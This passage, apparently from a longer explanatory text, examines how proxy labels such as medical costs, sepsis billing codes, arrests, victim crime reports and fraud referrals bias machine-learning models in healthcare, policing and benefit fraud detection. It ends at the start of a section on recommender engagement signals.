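The argument's weakness is that care management programmes don't generally reduce total costs. They mainly prevent the medical crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs are therefore closer to the programmes' purpose. Even with a perfect measure of illness, developers would be assuming that the sickest patients benefit most. A similar assumption did not hold in the American unemployment programme described earlier.

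After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the features or the training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the paper came out in October 2019, the change had been tested but was not yet in the product. The manufacturer and the researchers, who were working unpaid, planned to develop a better health measure for a future version, and the researchers hoped that other companies would follow.

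### What a stroke diagnosis measures

Diagnoses are a better label for illness than costs are, but they also depend on access to care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already pointed out in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017) that both the features and the outcomes in health data are measured imperfectly, and that algorithms can reproduce and even magnify the errors.

Stroke is a useful example because it seems like a plain fact. A blood vessel in the brain has either become blocked or burst, or it has not. For a stroke to appear in a hospital's records, though, the patient must go to hospital, a doctor must order a test, and someone must interpret the result correctly:

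P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care) × P(tested) × P(diagnosed)

Each factor after the first applies only to people who have had a stroke and reached that stage. Suppose 90% of stroke patients in one group seek care, doctors test 80% of those, and 95% of the tests lead to the right diagnosis. The hospital then records about 68% of the group's strokes. If only 70% of patients in another group seek care and doctors test 60% of those, the hospital records about 40% of that group's strokes, even with the same rate of correct diagnosis. A model trained on these records would underestimate the second group's stroke risk relative to the first's, as in the earlier example of two groups with equal need.

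The model's input features can make this worse. People who often see doctors accumulate diagnoses of every kind, and any stroke they have is more likely to be recorded. A model can therefore learn that a long medical history predicts stroke even when nothing in that history affects the brain. If doctors then used the model to decide whom to test, they would find more strokes among people who were already tested often and fewer among the rest, which could magnify the original error.

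There is evidence that the chance of being tested differs by race. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, studied patients in Florida, where later records let them identify strokes that doctors had initially missed. Doctors missed strokes roughly twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

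### How sepsis gets into a bill

Sepsis is harder to label than stroke because no single test can confirm it. It occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and about one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. A model that warned doctors a few hours early could save lives, but to train one, developers need many past cases in which they know whether the patient had sepsis and when it began.

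Billing records are a convenient source of such cases. A doctor writes notes, and a professional coder turns them into the standard codes that hospitals use for billing. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to identify sepsis in health records, describes how coding can miss cases. The doctor may name only the infection, or use an older term that the coder does not count as sepsis. A milder case may go uncoded because the patient has another diagnosis that uses more resources. The review finds that labels based on billing codes include few false cases but miss many real ones.

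Hospitals also have a financial reason to record more sepsis. The World Health Organization and others use a fairly narrow definition, while Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recognise an older, broader one. HHS-OIG's *Medicare Inpatient Hospital Billing for Sepsis* (2024), a work plan from the US health department's inspector general, raises the concern that hospitals take advantage of the broader definition to earn more. The inspector general announced a study of how hospitals billed for sepsis in 2023 and what the broader definition costs Medicare. *HHS's Increasing Focus on Sepsis* (Anishchenko and Murphy, 2026) reports that the study was still forthcoming in April 2026. By then, Medicare had proposed adding sepsis to its programme for reducing hospital readmissions, which would give hospitals another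 reason to care how they code it.

These incentives can change the data over time. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that growing awareness of sepsis, together with payments for more serious diagnoses, led clinicians to record it more diligently. Severe sepsis appeared to rise dramatically in insurance claims, but some of that rise may have come from better coding. A model trained on several years of codes would learn from changes in billing along with any changes in the disease.

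### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that over half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, developed with data from 405,000 patient encounters. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. It recalculated each hospital patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

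In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher who helped evaluate Epic's sepsis model, explains that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which patients doctors would recognise as having sepsis, and when. If doctors missed a case and nobody billed for it, the patient counted as healthy in the training data, even though an early warning system is supposed to help with such patients.

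Singh and his colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and reported the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's surveillance criteria or had a diagnosis code backed by clinical signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. By this standard, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

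A hospital using the model must also choose the score that triggers an alert. The Michigan hospital used a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that setting, the model flagged 18% of all patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (the positive predictive value), so clinicians would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model did catch 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

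Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which Epic disputed the findings. Epic said the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said their alert threshold was low, and better suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients than to ordinary doctors and nurses. It added that clinicians might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic also responded to the charge of secrecy, saying that hospital administrators who use the model can see its full formula.

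The point about thresholds is fair for false alarms, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer of them, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on any threshold. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, because even a weak model can be worth having if it finds people whom doctors overlook and its alerts don't take too much of the doctors' time.

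Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. The two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Supporting this explanation, Dutta and colleagues report that a study at another hospital tested version 1 against diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. The patients also differed, so the definition does not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and 0.83, but a model trained on billing codes should score higher when it is also tested against them.

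The same hospital reported that the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after it introduced alerts based on the model. If the alerts caused that drop, they were far more useful than the AUROC suggests. Dutta and colleagues doubt the estimate because the hospital identified sepsis patients by their billing codes. A campaign against sepsis makes staff look harder for it and record milder cases, so the death rate among recorded cases falls even if treatment hasn't improved.

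### Predictions made before doctors acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined the timing of the model's scores in a 2024 study of 77,000 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives three AUROC figures, as percentages, that cover different parts of the hospital stay:

- With scores from the whole stay, the figure was 87%.
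- With only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 62%.
- With only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, it was 53%, barely better than guessing.

Dutta and colleagues cite an even lower result from the same study, an AUROC of 0.47 for scores from before treatment began.

The likely reason is that some of the model's inputs reflected what doctors already suspected. For example, version 1 used antibiotics as a feature, and doctors usually give those to people they think have an infection. A score that rises after the prescription can be an accurate sign of sepsis, but by then the doctor doesn't need it. Such features helped the model predict its label, because Epic had dated the onset of sepsis by the same kind of medical decision.

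Version 1 also did badly in two county emergency departments in Texas, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Its median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half of its correct alerts gave no advance warning. Results elsewhere were mixed. Researchers studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to find out why accuracy varied so much between them (described in University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). A more favourable study by MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University in Ohio credited early warnings in an emergency department with better care (covered in Healthcare IT News, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

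### Version 2 and a clinical definition

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), the company began work on it in February 2021, a few months before the critical Michigan study appeared. The new version replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition that Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model.

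The Sepsis-3 definition requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction at around the same time. Researchers turn this into a rule that a computer can apply to medical records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) counted an infection as suspected if doctors took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period. For organ dysfunction, it required a rise of two points or more on a standard scale that covers the major organs.

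The new label no longer depends on hospital billing, but it still depends on what doctors do. A patient with sepsis who never gets a culture and antibiotics does not meet its criteria, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves such patients out. Neither the new label nor the old one therefore includes the cases that doctors miss completely.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients across 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When each model's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, version 2 had a positive predictive value of 0.13 to 0.26, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for version 1. They also repeated the analysis using only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a common check for sepsis).

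| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The small drop between the first two rows shows that version 2 still ranks patients well without clues from these orders. Version 1 largely failed that test in Michigan.

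Most of the new model's alerts are still false, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 encounters in the Michigan analysis, about 41 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of them, or 25. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or 163, so 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13%, were correct. If clinicians respond to each new score rather than once per patient, they handle 21 to 35 alerts for every sepsis case that begins within 12 hours.

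Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded people who met the sepsis criteria during that time. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

### How much of the gain came from the label?

Epic changed several other things along with the label, so the improvement in version 2 does not show how much the new label contributed. Version 2 combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, so it can capture more complicated patterns. Epic also revised the inputs, though they still include medication records. Each of the four health systems adjusted version 2 to its own past patients before using it, while version 1 used the same fixed weights everywhere. Any of these changes could have raised the AUROC even with the old billing label.

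The test also favoured version 2, because Sepsis-3 supplied both its training label and the correct answers, while version 1 had been trained on a different label. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to train version 2's type of model twice on the same patients and inputs, once with billed sepsis as the label and once with Sepsis-3. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for costs and chronic conditions.

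Another possible problem is that doctors at the four health systems could see version 2's alerts. An alert might lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help a patient qualify as a Sepsis-3 case. The alert could therefore make the model's prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

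Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a New England health system, without showing doctors the scores. They had trained the model on Sepsis-3 cases from the same health system and now tested it against three definitions of sepsis, each made for a different purpose. Sepsis-3 is often used in clinical research, Medicare's SEP-1 supports reports on hospital quality, and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event is used to track how common sepsis is.

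| Definition used as the test answer | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The positive predictive value for Sepsis-3 comes from an alert threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms. At that threshold, the model flagged about a fifth of all encounters. The figure for SEP-1 comes from a different threshold, so the values in the column are not directly comparable. The model had a higher AUROC for SEP-1 than for the definition it was trained on, so its accuracy does not come only from being tested on the same label used in training. But the number of sepsis cases more than doubled from one definition to another, even though the model and patients were the same in every row, so a hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis before it can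 say how accurate the model is.

Dutta and colleagues also looked at scores from before doctors acted. Accuracy barely changed under any of the definitions when the scores came from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they came from before the first lactate test. That drop was much larger than the one in the four-system study. The model may still rely somewhat on signs that a doctor is worried, at least in this health system.

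Even small differences in how researchers apply a single definition can change their results. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* applied three readings of Sepsis-3 to the same intensive care database and found between 867 and 2,178 admissions with sepsis, depending on the reading. With the definition fixed, the best model's AUROC was 1% to 5% higher than the other models', while changing how the researchers dated the onset of sepsis could move the AUROC by up to 6%.

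The unit of analysis has an even larger effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of version 2, found an AUROC of 0.86 when it evaluated each patient once and 0.62 when it evaluated every score separately. Positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. The lower figures are more relevant to a nurse deciding how to respond to an alert.

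Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2.

### When would a doctor start treatment?

Sepsis-3 may also date the onset of sepsis too late for an early warning. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and asked when they would begin antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that accurately predicted Sepsis-3 onset and advised treatment at that moment would be hours late by these clinicians' standards.

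In the four-system study, Version 2's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before Sepsis-3 onset, depending on the health system. At Emory and MetroHealth, where its AUROC was highest, the medians were 1.9 and 4.2 hours, both less than 7. The comparison with 7 hours is rough because it rests on only eight cases, and clinicians who read a prepared description may recognise sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

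Experts could instead label cases by judging each patient's full record. Al-Sultani and colleagues describe a project in which specialists from an 18-member committee did this for 375 visits by emergency patients. Two specialists reviewed each case independently, and a third joined if they disagreed. Epic had billing codes for 405,000 encounters when it built version 1, and hospitals had already paid for the coding.

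## What does a model learn from arrests and fraud investigations?

Like a stroke diagnosis, an arrest record comes at the end of a chain of events. After someone commits an offence, the police have to learn of it, record it, identify a suspect and decide to make an arrest:

P(arrest record) = P(offence) × P(police learn of it) × P(they record it) × P(they arrest the offender)

Victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports to the police, and officers on the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Drug possession and drunk driving rarely have a victim who calls, so records of them depend heavily on where officers patrol. Police also don't record every complaint they receive. In Kensington, they tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class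 residents. Racially mixed communities there were less willing to report crimes in the first place. An officer who finds an offender can also choose to give an informal warning, which usually leaves no record.

Two sets of American figures give a rough idea of how much these steps remove. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a national survey of how many crimes victims reported in 2018. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) gives the share of offences known to police in 16 states that led to an arrest between 2007 and 2016. The last column of the table is the product of the two.

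| Offence | Reported to police | Known offences that led to arrest | All offences that led to arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 61% | 50% | 31% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 50% | 19% |
| Robbery | 63% | 24% | 15% |
| Rape | 25% | 24% | 6% |

The years and places differ, so the products are approximate, but an aggravated assault seems to be about five times as likely as a rape to appear in arrest data. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a model trained on arrests could underestimate the risk from sex offenders and encourage judges to be too lenient with them.

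### Scores for people and forecasts for places

Courts and police forces use such records for two kinds of forecast, which Berk (2021) calls risk assessment and predictive policing. A risk assessment instrument scores a person, and judges in most American states consult one before trial or at sentencing. Its label is usually whether the police arrest that person again within a set period, such as two years, and its inputs include past arrests. Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Its label can be a crime report, which requires no suspect and so avoids the last step of the chain.

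Both sides in the best-known dispute about risk scores took the arrest label for granted. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, an instrument used in Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were more likely than White defendants to have had a high score. Critics replied that a given score predicted re-arrest about equally well for both groups. Researchers later proved that no instrument can generally meet both standards if the groups have different re-arrest rates. But both standards use re-arrest as the correct answer, so an instrument could meet either one and still be unfair as a predictor of crime.

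### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as the least biased label available, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. The racial make-up of people arrested for these crimes also roughly matches how victims describe their attackers in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues tested this view with incident reports that police agencies send to the FBI. The reports describe offenders even when nobody is arrested, so they can be used to calculate how often an offence leads to an arrest. The descriptions usually come from victims. The researchers kept about 3.5 million incidents that had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

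| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |

Police arrested White offenders at a higher rate for all five offences. The margin was wide for robbery and assault and narrow for murder and rape.

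Much of the difference comes from where the offences took place. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide figure for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

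Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police agencies with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations. Some of the variation may also come from agencies that report offences only after making an arrest.

The researchers also tried to account for the circumstances of each offence, such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. After this adjustment, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders than for Black offenders in robberies, but only 3% to 4% higher in assaults. These estimates also depended on which incidents the researchers emphasised. In rapes and simple assaults with Black victims, for example, White offenders appeared less likely to be arrested. No single adjustment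 for race would therefore correct the label.

A model trained on these arrests will tend to underestimate the risk from people in Memphis, where an assault is about half as likely to lead to an arrest as in Nashville. In Tennessee, this error would lower Black defendants' scores more than White defendants' scores. This is the opposite of the usual worry about arrest data, but it applies only to violent offences known to the police.

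### Offences that never reach the police

In national self-report surveys, Black men who use or sell drugs are more likely than White men who do so to report having been arrested. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used such surveys to estimate how unrecorded offences affect the apparent fairness of risk scores.

They started with 10,000 people in the criminal records of Harris County, Texas, and calculated each person's score on four instruments. They then compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The scores of the two groups were close. But people with equal arrest records may have committed very different numbers of offences, which the researchers estimated for each group and type of crime:

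offences = arrests / arrest rate

For example, if two groups each have 100 drug arrests, but police make an arrest for 5% of offences in one group and 2% in the other, the groups have committed 2,000 and 5,000 offences. Zilka and colleagues took the arrest rates from the surveys of offenders and from a national survey of crime victims. They assigned the missing offences to individuals at random, giving more to people who already had arrests for the same crime. They then matched people again on this fuller record. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, as a percentage of each instrument's range.

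| Instrument | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

On the first instrument, which scores people from 1 to 6, the gap rose from 0.06 points to 0.36. An auditor who compared people with equal arrest records would have missed most of the gap.

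The gap between Black and White people persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions. Its size is less certain than its direction because they had to apply national arrest rates to one Texas county and invent the unrecorded part of each person's history. The results for Hispanic people changed too much with the assumptions to support a conclusion.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, review the large literature on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime. They find that most tests of algorithmic bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime, and that few researchers have tried to calculate how much bias arrest records cause. The practical effect of risk scores also depends on how judges use them. Zilka and colleagues cite a study of Virginia which found that introducing a risk assessment instrument changed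 neither incarceration nor crime rates.

### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Builders might hope to correct for uneven policing by telling the model where each person lives. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this can backfire. Let Y be future arrests, Y\* future criminal behaviour, X the features a model already has and Z an extra feature. Write f for the best prediction of arrests from X alone, and g for the best prediction from X and Z together. Their theorem is equivalent to

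E[(g − Y\*)²] − E[(f − Y\*)²] = E[(g − f)²] − 2E[Cov(g, Y\* | X)]

The left side is the extra error that Z causes when the builders use predicted arrests as estimates of behaviour. The first term on the right measures how far Z moves the predictions, and it cannot be negative. The covariance measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions commit more crime. If on average they don't, the extra information in Z makes the model worse.

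Builders should leave out a feature that enters the prediction linearly if, given the other features, its correlation with the proxy label and its correlation with the target outcome have opposite signs. They can calculate the first correlation from their data, but they have not observed the target outcome, so they have to rely on outside evidence or assumptions for the second.

Living in a heavily policed neighbourhood can predict more arrests but fewer crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and only one of them lives in such a neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But where there are more police, it takes fewer offences to be arrested that many times, so the same person has probably committed fewer crimes and, if past behaviour is a guide, will commit fewer in future.

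Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe this situation with a set of linear equations in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, a person's past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Given past arrests, neighbourhood then has a covariance of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.064 with future behaviour. The same equations give the average squared error of each model:

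| Prediction uses | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Of the three models, the one with both features predicts arrests best and behaviour worst. It also ranks people poorly, with a correlation of 0.03 between its predictions and future behaviour, compared with 0.16 for the model that uses only past arrests.

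Neighbourhood may also affect behaviour. In these equations, leaving it out is better until its effect on behaviour reaches about 0.38, almost as strong as its direct effect on arrests. A feature can therefore do harm even when both correlations are positive, so the rule about opposite signs does not catch every harmful feature. But extra features generally help if the label's errors are independent of all the features.

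The researchers also used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. The records included later arrests but not later offences, so the researchers simulated the offences. They compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used the level of local policing. The smaller model predicted the simulated offences better when the researchers assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. The larger model predicted better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data cannot show which assumption is right.

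Health data allow a more direct test because they include measures of both need and cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the patient data from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The model trained without past costs and demographic details identified more patients with at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many places the programme had.

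### Would victims' reports be a better label?

PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of crime forecasts, said that it did not use arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. The makers of HunchLab, a rival, said that their crime data came from victims' reports. Such reports don't depend on whom officers choose to arrest, but they still depend on whether victims call the police.

Akpinar and colleagues tested how much unreported crime matters with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce had surveyed about 10,000 residents and published, for each of 19 districts, the share of people who had been victims of crime in the first half of 2014 and the share of those victims who had told the police. The share who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then deleted the crimes that victims would not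 have reported.

They trained a model similar to the one PredPol had published, which adapts a method for forecasting earthquakes. The expected rate of crime λ at place s and time t is

λ(s, t) = μ(s) + Σ g(t − tₖ, s − sₖ)

where μ is the place's usual rate and each term in the sum is a temporary increase caused by an earlier crime k nearby. Each simulated day, the model chose the 50 square kilometres with the highest expected crime. With data on every crime, it gave each district about the right number of these hot spots.

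Given only reported crimes, the model shifted hot spots toward districts where a larger share of victims report. Usaquén had the highest crime rate in the survey, with 18% of residents victimised, but only 13% of those victims reported it, or about 23 reports per 1,000 residents. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of them reported it, or about 36 per 1,000. The model gave Usaquén 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had, and Kennedy 126.1%. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be marked as a hot spot.

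Correcting each forecast by dividing it by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares, because the correction raised the forecast for every square in a district by the same proportion. A full correction would need a reporting rate for each square kilometre. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime occurred.

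The errors did not consistently favour richer or poorer areas. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while Kennedy is mostly working and lower class. The simulation left out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting, so it shows that victims' reports can mislead a model, but not how much they do so in a real city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) still applies the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood in Baltimore, and acknowledges that different rates would affect its results.

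### Geolitica's forecasts in Plainfield

The real forecasts made by PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) are hard to test. If officers visit a location and no crime occurs, either the forecast was wrong or their presence deterred someone. Plainfield, New Jersey, was an exception because its police bought the software but, according to officials, never used it to direct patrols. The Markup, a news organisation, compared the forecasts with the town's crime reports and patrol records, and explains its method in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023).

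Geolitica made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield between February 25 and December 18, 2018, each naming a type of crime, a police shift of nearly 12 hours and a box about 500 feet across. The Markup removed 129 predictions for places that officers happened to visit. It enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, and counted each remaining prediction as correct if someone reported a matching crime inside the box during the shift.

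Fewer than 100 of Geolitica's remaining 23,631 predictions were correct, or less than 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. These percentages understate the software's performance, because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types. If each had matched one prediction, the success rate would still have been only 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of reported crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this only slightly better than picking locations at random.

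Unreported crimes probably don't explain the poor result. The Markup cites a federal report finding that 41% of violent crime victims told the police. If unreported robberies and assaults were as likely as reported ones to match a prediction, the success rate for those crimes would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

However, a test against police records cannot show whether forecasts send patrols to the right neighbourhoods. The Markup had earlier found that Geolitica's predictions in 38 jurisdictions fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino areas. Those areas may have had more crime, or their residents may have reported a larger share of it. Federal surveys have found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims are more likely to call the police. Geolitica learned from crime reports, so a test that uses reports as the correct answers would share any bias in reporting. A model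 like the one in the Bogotá simulation could pass this test while missing crime in Usaquén.

Forecasts from similar records have had better results elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, and police made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction.

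The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, but said it had not bought the company's code for predicting crime.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling the person or assessing personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. Other tools that police use to assess a person's risk of offending count as high-risk, which brings additional duties for their developers. The ban concerns individuals, so it does not generally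 cover forecasts for places. It also depends on what a score is based on, regardless of whether the system learned to predict arrests or crimes, so it does not by itself prevent developers from using arrests as a label for crime.

### Fraud in benefit claims

Welfare agencies face a similar problem because their records cover only the fraud they suspected or found. In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance on their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record published by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a supervised learning system that scores these requests for risk before the department pays. In 2024–25, DWP provided new claimants with 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

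According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the DWP's system learned from past claimants' data and fraud referrals, and flags claims that could contain fraud or error for a caseworker to review. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but a claim can also be wrong because someone misunderstood a question. Showing that a claim is incorrect is usually easier than proving what the claimant intended, so it is tempting to use incorrect claims as a stand-in for fraud. A model trained on that label would also learn to flag people who struggle with the rules, such as those with complicated circumstances or limited English. Referrals have a different weakness, because they exist only for claims that someone already found suspicious.

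An internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports. The department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Fraud rates could differ between groups, so the disparities do not prove label bias, but past referrals cannot rule it out. Thorough checks of a random sample of requests would provide better evidence.

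DWP defends the system as a reasonable way to protect public money. Its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) credits the system with helping to cut the estimated scale of advances fraud by more than half. The direct savings are much smaller, at less than £5 million over three years, according to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* They came from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff reviewed and rejected. According to the letter, wider improvements in controls indirectly prevented much more fraud.

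This was still the department's only deployed machine learning model in October 2025, when the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported four others in development and testing. The department had already piloted models for claims involving self-employment, savings, housing and people who live together. In these areas, an honest mistake can be especially hard to tell from fraud. For example, two people who share a home may not know whether the rules treat them as a couple.

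## What do clicks and watch time tell a recommender about its users?

A click doesn't show why someone clicked, just as an incorrect benefit claim doesn't show what the claimant intended. Yet recommenders, which choose and order posts, videos or products for each user, learn mostly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and watch time. Platforms collect enormous numbers of these records, and users seldom tell them directly what they want to see.

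### How a platform ranks posts

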